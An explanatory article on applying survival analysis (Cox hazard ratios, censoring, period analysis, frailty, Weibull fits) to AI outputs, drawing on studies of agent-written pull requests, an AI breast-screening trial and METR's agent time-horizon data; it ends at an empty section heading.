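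Separating age from calendar time is difficult because an output's merge date plus its age always equals the current date. If the hazard for code merged in January falls through the spring, the code may be maturing, or the project may be getting quieter. Comparing it with code merged in March helps, since that code reaches the same ages in different months. But even with many merge dates, a steady trend in one of the three quantities can be rewritten as steady trends in the other two, so the data alone aren't enough to divide the trend among them. That requires outside information, such as the date the project adopted a scanner.

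Rahman and colleagues faced this problem because the median merge date was June 18, 2025 for the supervised assistants' PRs, but April 9 for those of people and of Devin. The assistants' code therefore typically reached any given age ten weeks later than the other code. In the main analysis, which compares code within repositories and weights each PR equally, the HR was 0.76 for the assistants and 0.95 for Devin. Among PRs merged from May 16 onwards, the assistants' HR was similar, at 0.73, while Devin's fell to 0.61, based on only 133 PRs.

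Comparing code only within the same repository and merge month raised the assistants' HR to 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month contained both agent and human PRs, but the assistants' apparent advantage may come partly from when their code was merged.

### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

Security holes are hard to catch within any window, because software can work perfectly for years with one in it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last from introduction to fix. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in the browser project Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which has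 a constant hazard.

With a constant hazard, the share of vulnerabilities fixed within a window of length w is 1 − exp(−w/m), where m is the average lifetime.

| Window | Average lifetime 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 90 days | 11.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 150 days | 18.6% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| 1 year | 39.3% | 22.1% | 13.3% |

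If vulnerabilities in agent code stay hidden for four years on average, a five-month study will detect about one in ten of them. The share may be even lower, because the published averages include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually fixed, not those still hidden. A study with a short window can still compare how often agent and human code needs early security fixes, but it provides very little information about how many vulnerabilities either contains.

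AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities should shorten these lifetimes, but they could also raise the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year. Suppose a project normally fixes ten vulnerabilities a year, with an average age of four years. In 2026 it runs an AI scanner and also fixes the forty old vulnerabilities the scanner finds, which have an average age of eight years. The average age of the vulnerabilities fixed that year rises from 4 to 7.2 years, even though the scanner shortened the lifetimes of all forty.

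A surge of discoveries in 2026 could therefore lengthen recorded lifetimes even if real lifetimes are getting shorter. It is more useful to compare the chance of discovering a vulnerability of a given age in 2026 with the chance for one of the same age in 2025. That comparison requires an estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain hidden, which no list of discoveries contains. It is too early to say how long hidden vulnerabilities in code written in 2026 will last. Fixes also take time, so a tool that halves the time to discovery may reduce the time to repair by much less.

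### Failures that have not reached the record

Some outputs have already failed when a study closes but are recorded as event-free because nobody has reported the failure yet. A customer may lose an order on Friday and not complain until the following month. This reporting delay differs from censoring, where the output has not failed by its last day of observation.

Delay makes the newest outputs look too good. Imagine that a company accepts 100 AI-written scripts at the start of every month, and that 10 of each batch fail during their first month. The company records 4 of those failures in the same month, 4 more in the next, and the last 2 in the month after that. At the end of June its records look like this:

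| Batch | True first-month failures | Recorded by June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 10 |
| May | 10 | 8 |
| June | 10 | 4 |

First-month failures appear to have fallen from 10% to 4% with the latest model only because there has been less time for reports to arrive.

The simplest remedy is to wait and leave out any batch whose reports are still coming in. Epidemiologists who need faster answers divide the recorded count by the share of reports that normally arrive by that point. For June this gives 4/0.4, or 10. The correction is unreliable for small counts, since one extra report in June would raise the estimate to 12.5. It also gives wrong estimates when the delay changes. If a new AI tool sorted complaints so quickly that 8 of the June failures were on record by June 30, the old correction would give an estimate of 20.

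Git records a commit as soon as somebody makes it, so reporting delay is a small problem for a study of modifications once it has the repository's history. Studies of crashes, security incidents or harm to patients depend on somebody noticing the event and recording it.

### A window that ends at the next screening

Breast screening has a sensible built-in window, which lasts until the next screening. If a reading misses a cancer, the woman may notice a lump before then. Doctors call a cancer found this way an interval cancer. If none appears, the next screening offers another chance to find the missed cancer.

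Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The researchers then counted interval cancers over two years.

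| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers the screening caught, divided by that number plus the number that surfaced in the interval. For the AI group it is 338/(338 + 82). Nobody could have calculated it on the day of the reading, because the missed cancers were still unknown. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

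The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening or later, and catching them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Data from the first interval can't distinguish these cases, but later rounds can help. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next screening should find fewer in the AI group.

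Randomisation also solves the calendar problem, because both groups went through the same months with the same hospitals. But the full results appeared almost five years after the trial began in April 2021.

### When the model is gone before its outputs have aged

Five years is a very long time in AI, and even a one-year curve may describe an agent that few people still use. Rahman and colleagues found that from January to June 2026, Devin opened PRs in only 6 of the 215 repositories they had studied, and that 724 of its 780 PRs went to one of them. A buyer choosing an agent today could reasonably ask why last year's failures matter.

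They matter to whoever maintains last year's code, which stays in a project after the agent has gone. The buyer can get a more current curve without waiting a year, by a method similar to the one demographers use to calculate life expectancy. Demographers take this year's death rates at every age and work out how long people would live if those rates held, so they don't have to wait for today's newborns to grow old. In the 1990s Hermann Brenner and Olaf Gefeller applied the idea to cancer survival and called it period analysis.

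It works because outputs enter a study at different times. In any recent quarter, some outputs are new and others are six or nine months old, so together they give a current hazard for every age. Suppose a team accepts 100 outputs at the start of each quarter and replaces its model each time. The table shows failures as a fraction of the outputs at risk.

| Accepted in | First 3 months | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
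|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 20/100 | 12/80 | 6/68 | **3/62** |
| Quarter 2 | 15/100 | 10/85 | **5/75** | |
| Quarter 3 | 12/100 | **8/88** | | |
| Quarter 4 | **8/100** | | | |

Only the first batch has a full year of follow-up, and 59% of it survived. The Kaplan-Meier estimate from all four batches together is 67%. Period analysis uses only the bold cells, which all describe what happened in the fourth quarter:

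S(12 months) = (1 − 8/100) × (1 − 8/88) × (1 − 5/75) × (1 − 3/62) = 0.74.

In medicine the difference can be just as large. Brenner (2002), in *Long-term survival rates of cancer patients achieved by the end of the 20th century*, used period analysis to estimate 20-year survival for US cancer patients at 51%, after allowing for other causes of death. The older method, which followed patients diagnosed decades earlier, gave about 40%.

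The 74% is the survival of a hypothetical output that faces the fourth quarter's hazard at every age, and three of the four hazards come from older models' outputs. This matters more for AI outputs than for cancer patients, because a patient diagnosed ten years ago can benefit from a new drug, but finished code doesn't improve when a newer model is released. Period analysis is good at detecting changes that affect outputs of all ages, such as better maintenance, but much slower to detect improvements in the model itself.

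If the newest model's outputs are also less likely to fail at later ages, their true one-year survival will be above 74%. If the model avoids more of the obvious mistakes but leaves more that take months to surface, survival could be well below 74%. A sudden search for old defects would raise the hazard at every age for one quarter, and the period curve would be calculated as if that increase were permanent. Averaging over two or more quarters makes the curve steadier but less current.

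## Comparing two sources of outputs with hazard ratios

Most of the hazard ratios quoted so far come from the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972. The model compares the hazards of two groups without assuming how the hazard changes with age, but it does assume that the ratio between the two hazards stays constant. That assumption often fails for merged code.

### The Cox model and its partial likelihood

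Let x be 1 for an output from an agent and 0 for one from a person. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, write the model as

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(bx).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which is the hazard of a human output at age t and can have any shape. An agent output has the hazard h₀(t) × exp(b), so exp(b) is the hazard ratio. The exponent can include other features. For example, Rahman and colleagues include the number of lines a PR adds and the number of files it changes.

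We can estimate b without knowing h₀. For each failure, we calculate the probability that this output would be the one to fail, out of all the outputs still at risk. That probability is the output's hazard divided by the sum of all their hazards. Since h₀(t) multiplies every hazard in the fraction, it cancels. The product of these fractions over all failures is the partial likelihood, and the estimate of b is the value that maximizes it.

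Suppose a study follows three agent outputs and three human ones, and three of the six fail. Write r for the hazard ratio exp(b).

| Day | Failure | Agent outputs at risk | Human outputs at risk | Chance that this output fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | human | 3 | 3 | 1/(3r + 3) |
| 20 | agent | 3 | 2 | r/(3r + 2) |
| 40 | human | 2 | 2 | 1/(2r + 2) |

The three outputs that never fail appear only in the denominators. If r is 1, the product is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.0083. The product is largest, 0.0107, at r = 0.43, so the estimated hazard of an agent output is 43% of a human output's. With six outputs, the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 4.8. The estimate depends only on the order of the failures, so moving the last one from day 40 to day 400 would not change it.

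A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that if developers modify 1 in 1,000 of the untouched human lines on a given day, they modify 0.8 in 1,000 of the untouched agent lines on the same day.

A hazard ratio is not a ratio of risks. If it is constant, the two survival functions are linked by

S_agent(t) = S_human(t)^HR.

With a hazard ratio of 0.5 for agent outputs relative to human ones, if 90% of human outputs survive a year, 94.9% of agent outputs do, and the agent's risk of failure is about half the human one. If only 10% of human outputs survive, 31.6% of agent outputs do, and the risks are 68% for the agent and 90% for the human. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the difference in survival, and *Standardised survival probabilities* warns that a statistically significant hazard ratio can accompany a difference too small to matter.

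### Giving each project its own baseline

Suppose that outputs in busy projects have a hazard of 0.10 a month and those in quiet projects 0.01, regardless of who wrote them. An agent has 80 of its 100 outputs in busy projects, and people have 20 of their 100 there. In the first month, about 8.2 of the agent's outputs and 2.8 of the people's fail. A model that pools the projects would estimate the agent's hazard at almost three times the human one, although the two hazards are equal within every project.

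Stratification removes this problem by giving each project its own baseline:

h_r(t | x) = h₀ᵣ(t) × exp(bx),

where r now stands for the repository. When an output fails, the model compares it only with the outputs at risk in the same repository. If all of those come from the agent, exp(b) cancels too, so a repository with only one kind of code tells the model nothing about the difference.

Stratifying by repository loses much of the AIDev data, because only repositories with code from both sources contribute to the comparison. Rahman and colleagues found human-written code alongside code from the supervised assistants in 128 of the 215 repositories, but alongside Devin code in only 31. Repositories with Devin code also have more contributors than the others (a median of 9 against 4), so a pooled comparison partly compares different kinds of project. With each line counting once, Devin's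 hazard ratio is 0.90 when the model pools all repositories, 0.62 when it pools only the 31 shared ones, and 1.06 when it stratifies them. All three intervals are wide and include 1.

Pooling can create effects as well as hide them. In Gurov's pooled model, lines inside loops seemed to be removed more slowly (hazard ratio 0.927) and lines in error-handling blocks faster (1.069), and both results looked statistically significant. Giving each project its own level of hazard changed the ratios to 1.030 and 0.937. Projects that use many loops also differ in how much code they remove, and the pooled ratio for loops included that difference.

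### A ratio that changes with age

Under proportional hazards, the hazard ratio is the same at every age. The usual check is the Schoenfeld test, which compares the features of each output that fails with the model's expected average among the outputs at risk at that age, and tests whether the difference changes with age. With hundreds of thousands of lines, the test also detects trivial departures, so a rejection is a reason to examine how the ratio changes with age rather than to discard the model.

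The test rejects proportional hazards in the AIDev data, and the departure is large. The simplest response is to split the follow-up into periods and estimate a hazard ratio for each, using only the lines that are still unmodified when the period starts. Rahman and colleagues did this for all agents together, comparing within repositories and weighting each PR equally.

| Age of the code | Agent HR | 95% interval |
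|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1.01 | 0.83–1.23 |
| Day 14 to day 90 | 0.85 | 0.72–1.01 |
| After day 90 | 0.65 | 0.53–0.80 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 |

Developers modified agent and human lines at the same rate for the first two weeks, but after three months they modified agent lines about a third less often. The single hazard ratio of 0.83 averages over these changes. Bartlett and colleagues point out that such an average depends on the pattern of censoring, so two studies of the same code could produce different hazard ratios just because one stopped earlier.

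Gurov gives a starker example. Over a line's whole life, declarations have a hazard ratio for removal of 0.83 compared with control-flow lines such as conditions. But the ratio is 0.49 in the first ninety days and there is no difference after that, so 0.83 is not a good description at any age.

Analysts should fix the periods before they look at the curves. Rahman and colleagues noticed only after looking that Devin's lines seemed to do badly in their first week, with a within-repository hazard ratio of 1.72 and a p-value of 0.007. They then split the 31 repositories randomly into halves, chose an early period using one half and tested it on the other. The effect did not reappear in any of five such splits.

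### Survivors who are no longer alike

Hazard ratios for separate periods can mislead even in a randomised trial, because randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start, and the survivors in each group may later differ. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán drew attention to this problem in 2010. In a large trial of hormone therapy, the hazard ratio for the treated women fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, as if a harmful treatment had become protective. Hernán's explanation was that the treatment had brought forward events among the most vulnerable women, so fewer of them remained in the treated group.

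Dumas and Stensrud describe a hypothetical breast-cancer trial in which the hazard ratio changes over time although no patient's response to the drug does. In half the patients, the drug halves a yearly hazard of 0.05. The other half have a yearly hazard of 0.10, and the drug has no effect on them. The overall hazard ratio falls from 0.83 in the first year to 0.78 by the fifth, because the patients who respond to the drug also live longer and make up a growing share of the survivors.

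Something similar could explain part of the fall from 1.01 to 0.65 in the AIDev data. Suppose agents write less durable application code than people but more durable tests. If developers generally change application code sooner than tests, tests make up a growing share of the unmodified lines, and the agents' hazard ratio falls with age even though no line becomes less likely to be modified.

How much this matters depends on how strong the hidden differences are and how common the event is. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that doubled the hazard throughout. In one set of trials, half the participants also had an unmeasured trait that raised their hazard tenfold, and 31.5% of all participants had the event within ten years. The Cox model estimated the treatment's overall hazard ratio at about 1.8 instead of 2, and its ratio for the tenth year at about 1.5. The biases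 became very large only when the trait had a stronger effect or events were more common. In AIDev, developers modified about three in ten lines by the end, with each PR weighted equally, so a moderate distortion is plausible. Abrahamowicz and colleagues also stress that a hazard ratio can change because the treatment's effect really does change over time. A kidney transplant, for instance, raises mortality in the first weeks and lowers it later.

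Bartlett and colleagues defend the hazard ratio as a causal measure for claims about populations. In a randomised trial, it compares the hazard among those who would survive to a given age if everybody had the treatment with the hazard among those who would survive if nobody did. These can be different people, which is why Dumas and Stensrud think the ratio has no straightforward causal meaning. The dispute has little practical consequence, since both groups favour comparing survival probabilities at fixed ages. Comparing S(90) for agent code with S(90) for human code avoids the problem of differing survivors, because each describes all the outputs that started, including those that have already failed.

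Comparing survival at fixed ages also helps show how large a difference the late hazard ratio of 0.65 represents. With each line counted once, 88.8% of the supervised assistants' lines, 88.2% of Devin's and 90.4% of human lines were still unmodified after 30 days. The survival curves crossed between about day 45 and day 60, and the agents' curves were higher for most of the following months. In the PR-weighted data, agent lines stayed unmodified for an average of only 2.2 days longer than human lines over the first 150 days, with an interval from 3.4 days shorter to 7.9 days longer, and most of the agents' advantage, if it is real, comes later.

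A survival difference doesn't by itself adjust for differences between projects. An analyst can adjust for them by calculating the survival difference at a fixed age within each project and then averaging over projects. This requires enough outputs from both sources in each project.

### Lines, pull requests and blocks

Before fitting any of these models, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each piece of code. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a repository with 100 human PRs. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody ever changes them. Developers have modified 91% of the lines, but the code from only 1% of the PRs.

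In AIDev, half of Devin's lines are in its five largest PRs, including a huge one to pdfme. Developers modified 5.5% of the lines in those five PRs and 37.5% of the lines in the other 407. The hazard ratio between Devin's code and human code, pooled across repositories, therefore depends on whether each line or each PR gets equal weight.

| What counts once | Devin HR (95% interval) | Supervised assistants' HR |
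|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 (0.43–1.89) | 0.89 |
| Each PR | 1.19 (0.91–1.55) | 0.72 |
| Each unbroken block of added lines | 1.56 (1.07–2.28) | 0.83 |

The right weighting depends on the question. A maintainer who wants to know how much of Devin's existing code will need rewriting should count lines, and the pdfme PR should then count in proportion to its size. Someone deciding whether to accept Devin's next PR should count PRs, because one enormous PR is weak evidence about a typical one. Counting blocks gives great weight to PRs that make small changes in many places. The supervised assistants' lines are spread more evenly over their PRs, and their hazard ratio is below 1 whether we count lines, PRs or blocks.

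Some studies save computing time by following only a limited number of lines from each PR, which can unintentionally change the weights. When Rahman and colleagues capped each PR at 20 files and each file at 100 lines, Devin's ratio per line rose from 0.90 to 1.29, because the caps discarded most of the lines in the largest PRs.

### Why 466,390 lines can be worth about 200

A standard Cox analysis treats every line as an independent observation. But one commit can delete a whole file, and one decision to drop a feature can remove thousands of lines. In Gurov's data, when lines added in one commit were later deleted, two-thirds of them disappeared together in a single later commit. If ten PRs add 100 lines each, and developers always keep or delete a PR's lines together, the study has ten independent observations rather than 1,000.

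Clustered standard errors allow lines in the same repository to be related in any way, as long as the repositories are independent of each other. They do this by first adding up the contributions of all the lines in each repository, then measuring how much these totals vary between repositories.

When lines are treated as independent, Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 has an interval from 0.882 to 0.910, which seems to show that developers modify Devin's code later than human code. Clustering errors by repository widens the interval to between 0.425 and 1.889, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The standard error is about 48 times larger. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 466,390 Devin and human lines give about as much information here as 200 independent lines would, which is close to the number of repositories.

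Rahman and colleagues repeated the pooled comparison of Devin and human code in 22 of their 88 analyses, varying how they tracked, counted and weighted the code. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 supported the conclusion that developers modify Devin's code sooner. Clustering by PR reduced that number to nine, and clustering by repository reduced it to three, all of which counted blocks. Clustering by PR is not enough because PRs in the same repository share maintainers, formatters and releases. The intervals by period in the AIDev table above were clustered only by PR, so they are probably too narrow.

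Gurov found the same problem in his model of fifteen features. Clustering by repository made the intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine of the fifteen effects were no longer significant. For example, the p-value for whether a line was committed at night rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22.

More lines per project can't solve this, because the hazard ratio varies between projects. In the repository wandb/weave, developers modified 17.2% of the supervised assistants' lines and 93.2% of the human ones. In lyqht/mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of the assistants' lines and 1.3% of the human ones. If the logarithm of the hazard ratio varies between projects with standard deviation s, the average estimated from K projects has a standard error of s/√K even when each project's ratio is known exactly. With s = 0.5 and 25 projects, the standard error is 0.10, so an estimated hazard ratio of 1 would have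 an interval from 0.82 to 1.22 however many lines each project contained. Halving the standard error would require 100 projects.

Having few projects also weakens a finding of "no difference". With 31 shared repositories, the line-by-line comparison within repositories has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Devin's hazard is below 0.32 or above 3.13 times the human one. The estimate of 1.06 (interval 0.41 to 2.08) is therefore compatible with Devin's code being much better or much worse than human code. For the supervised assistants, with 128 shared repositories, the limits are 0.63 and 1.58.

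### Tasks, authors and rejected code

PRs in the same repository can still involve very different tasks. Fixes make up 41.3% of the supervised assistants' PRs and 35.0% of the human ones, while Devin more often adds features. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared code within the same repository and type of task, which hardly changed the assistants' hazard ratio (0.77 instead of 0.76). But the task labels don't separate easy fixes from hard ones. If developers keep the hard ones and give the agents the rest, the agents' code will probably last longer for a reason unrelated to its quality.

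Test files also hold more of the assistants' lines (35.6%) than of the human ones (24.1%), and lines in test files tend to last longer. When the model also adjusts for each file's age and recent changes, whether it is a test file and whether the PR created it, the hazard ratio for all agents rises from 0.83 to 0.88. Depending on the question, that adjustment may go too far. If an agent's code lasts longer because the agent habitually puts new code in new files, adjusting for new files removes a real effect of using the agent.

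Some of the PRs counted as agent work turned out to be human work. In the audit of agent PRs, among those that belonged to the study, the agent had made substantive changes in 98.4% of Devin's PRs but only 82.8% of the assistants'. Leaving out the human work only changed the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.84.

The human group is harder to verify. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 of its PRs and estimated that automation bots had opened 21.0% of them, and that 5.5% showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed. The bots added only 676 of the 378,756 human lines, so they hardly affect a line-by-line comparison, though they could matter more when each PR counts equally. AI help that left no trace cannot be counted. If such code behaves like other agent code, it makes the two groups more alike and pulls the ratio towards 1. The approximate ratios changed only slightly under the assumption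 that up to 8.9% of human lines were really agent code, to between 0.78 and 0.87 for the assistants and between 0.84 and 0.93 for Devin.

The hardest problem is that the cohort contains only merged PRs, and reviewers accept agent and human PRs at different rates. In the 256 repositories that passed the study's filters, 50% of agent PRs had been merged, compared with 76% of human PRs.

Selection like this can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent submits 50 good PRs and 50 faulty ones, while people submit 80 good ones and 20 faulty ones. Reviewers distrust the agent, so they inspect its work closely and merge 45 of its good PRs and 5 of the faulty ones. They check their colleagues' work less closely and merge 64 good PRs and 12 faulty ones. The merge rates are 50% and 76%, as in AIDev. Of the merged PRs, 10% of the agent's are faulty, compared with about 16% of the human ones, even though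 the agent submitted more than twice as many faulty PRs. A Cox model of the merged code would correctly show that the agent's code fails less often, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent is the better programmer.

To compare the sources themselves, a study would have to follow every submission from the day it arrives and count rejection as a possible outcome. Stratifying by repository doesn't correct for unequal review, because the review is unequal within each repository. Randomly assigning tasks to agents and people wouldn't correct for it either if follow-up still started at the merge.

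## Why the failure rate of a group falls with age

Among AI-enabled medical devices, first recalls became rarer with time on the market. The devices may have become safer as their makers fixed early problems, or they may not have changed at all, and the troublesome ones were recalled first. Similarly, a merged function that has lasted a year may have become safer, or it may always have been one of the better ones.

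### Fragile and sturdy outputs

Demographers had this problem with death rates. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for populations whose members differ in how long they are likely to live. They use "frailty" to mean an unobserved factor that multiplies an individual's hazard, so someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard hazard at every age.

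Suppose an agent delivers 100 outputs. Fifty are fragile, with a hazard of 0.20 a month, and fifty are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.02. Both hazards stay constant forever, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, write the hazard of such a mixed group as a weighted average. Here it is

h(t) = π(t) × 0.20 + (1 − π(t)) × 0.02,

where π(t) is the fragile share of the outputs that have survived to age t, or exp(−0.20t) / (exp(−0.20t) + exp(−0.02t)).

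| Age in months | Fragile outputs left | Sturdy outputs left | Fragile share | Group hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.110 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 47.1 | 37% | 0.086 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 25% | 0.066 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 39.3 | 10% | 0.039 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 30.9 | 1% | 0.022 |

The group's hazard falls by almost two-thirds in a year, although no output has changed. Only the evidence about each one has changed: an output that has lasted a year has a 90% chance of being sturdy, up from 50% on the day of delivery. (The cure models from earlier are the extreme case, in which the sturdy group has a hazard of zero.)

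Vaupel and Yashin apply the same reasoning to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall even if each person's risk is constant, provided some have reformed and others are incorrigible, because the incorrigible ones soon reoffend and leave the group. Engineers often see a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate of a batch of devices falls, levels off and then rises. The early fall may come from a few defective devices failing while the others slowly wear out, and a study that stops early would show only the fall.

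The group's hazard can fall even while every output's own hazard rises. If each hazard in the example grew by 5% a month, it would be 80% higher after a year, but the group's hazard would still drop from 0.11 to 0.052. Ignoring differences in frailty therefore hides deterioration. Vaupel and colleagues found that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age.

Selection can also reverse a comparison, as it may have done in the trial of hormone therapy. If a second agent's fragile outputs had a hazard of only 0.10, with everything else the same, it would be the better agent. But from the eleventh month its surviving outputs would have the higher group hazard (0.042 against 0.039 at month 12), because more of its fragile outputs would have survived. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that some crossovers between the death rates of advantaged and disadvantaged populations arise this way.

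Failure dates alone aren't enough to tell which of the two explanations is true. If all 100 outputs were identical and each one's hazard fell from 0.11 to 0.039 over the year, the survival curve could be the same as for a group of outputs that differ. The explanation still matters to a maintainer deciding whether to test the survivors. If the outputs have matured, every survivor has a hazard of 0.039, so there are no riskier ones to find. If they differ, about one survivor in ten still has a hazard of 0.20, and a test that could find those few would be worth running.

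Researchers need more than one observation per output to tell the explanations apart. These are hard to get for merged code but easier to get for an agent's run (a single attempt at a task), because researchers can repeat the attempt as often as they like.

### A half-life for AI agents

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks of varying length, measured by how long a person would need to complete them. It fits a curve of success against task length and reports the agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR estimated this horizon at 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 80% horizon at 15 minutes.

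The philosopher Toby Ord read the curve as a survival curve, with minutes of human task time as the clock. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard h for each of those minutes, so

S(t) = exp(−ht),

and the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour ones. A long task might behave this way if it is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them sinks the whole attempt. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. That would be 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to the measured 15.

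The usual next step is the Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews later fits to METR's data, which gave a k of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most for very short and very long tasks. This table gives the chance of success for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

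| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since adding a parameter never makes the fit worse. He noted that k had barely changed as AI models improved over the years. The gains came from a longer time scale, which lowers the hazard by the same factor throughout a task.

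Ord was much less sure about horizons at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord saw nothing in the data to decide between the two curves.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR's tasks differ from one another, as the 100 outputs did. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.20 a minute, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.02. The table for the outputs applies with minutes in place of months, so the agent completes 44% of 12-minute tasks and 31% of 24-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 44% at 12 minutes would fall to 19% at 24 minutes. A Weibull curve through the 44% and 31% success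 rates has a k of 0.49, so the hazard seems to fall during a task even though it is constant in every task.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao worked out its consequences. If difficulty multiplies the hazard and has the same distribution at every task length, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the true shape within tasks is 0.6 or more. A constant or rising hazard within tasks can produce the same curve. More tasks or better measurement can't distinguish these cases, because each task has only one length. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

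That removes the main reason for Ord's change of view. It doesn't show that his original proposal was right, because a constant hazard is only one of the shapes that remain possible.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs help reveal a mixture of easy and hard tasks because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example, the agent completes 44% of 12-minute tasks. If all those tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 19% of the time. With the mixture, both succeed 31% of the time.

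That is the same 31% as for a single run of a 24-minute task. When the hazard is constant within each task, two 12-minute runs carry the same total hazard as one 24-minute run. Zhao's general rule is

Pr(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long. The equivalent task is more than twice as long if the hazard falls, and less than twice as long if it rises. So we can work out k from the distance between the single-run curve and the both-succeed curve.

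Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. No 95% interval in the main analyses indicated a falling hazard. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many indicated a rising one. When Zhao paired only runs from different batches, this was true of all five such models in the older release and three of the five that allowed this comparison in the newer one. But the finding is fragile, because when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise. Runs that fail together for a shared reason, such as a server fault, would also make the hazard seem to rise.

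### The same steps inside a longer task

All these calculations also assume that the first 12 minutes of a 24-minute task are as hard as a 12-minute task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success drops faster with length, and the hazard seems to rise within a task even if it doesn't. Checking runs partway through can reveal this, which final outcomes alone usually can't.

Zhao therefore built a task in which a program can check every step. The model starts with a number, and at each step it multiplies the current number by one value from a list and adds another. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The drop appeared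 in three further experiments, one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The result shows that the assumption can fail in a way that makes hazards seem to rise. It doesn't prove that METR's long tasks have harder beginnings, because the two models are small and the task is artificial.

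The checkpoints also make it possible to test whether the hazard changes within runs of the same length. In the first experiment, if the second half of each problem had been only as risky as the first, the share of 48-step runs that were right throughout would have been 49.5 percentage points higher. This is direct evidence that the hazard rises during the run, at least for some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate number, errors fell to about the level of a short task.

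### Twenty chances to stop waiting

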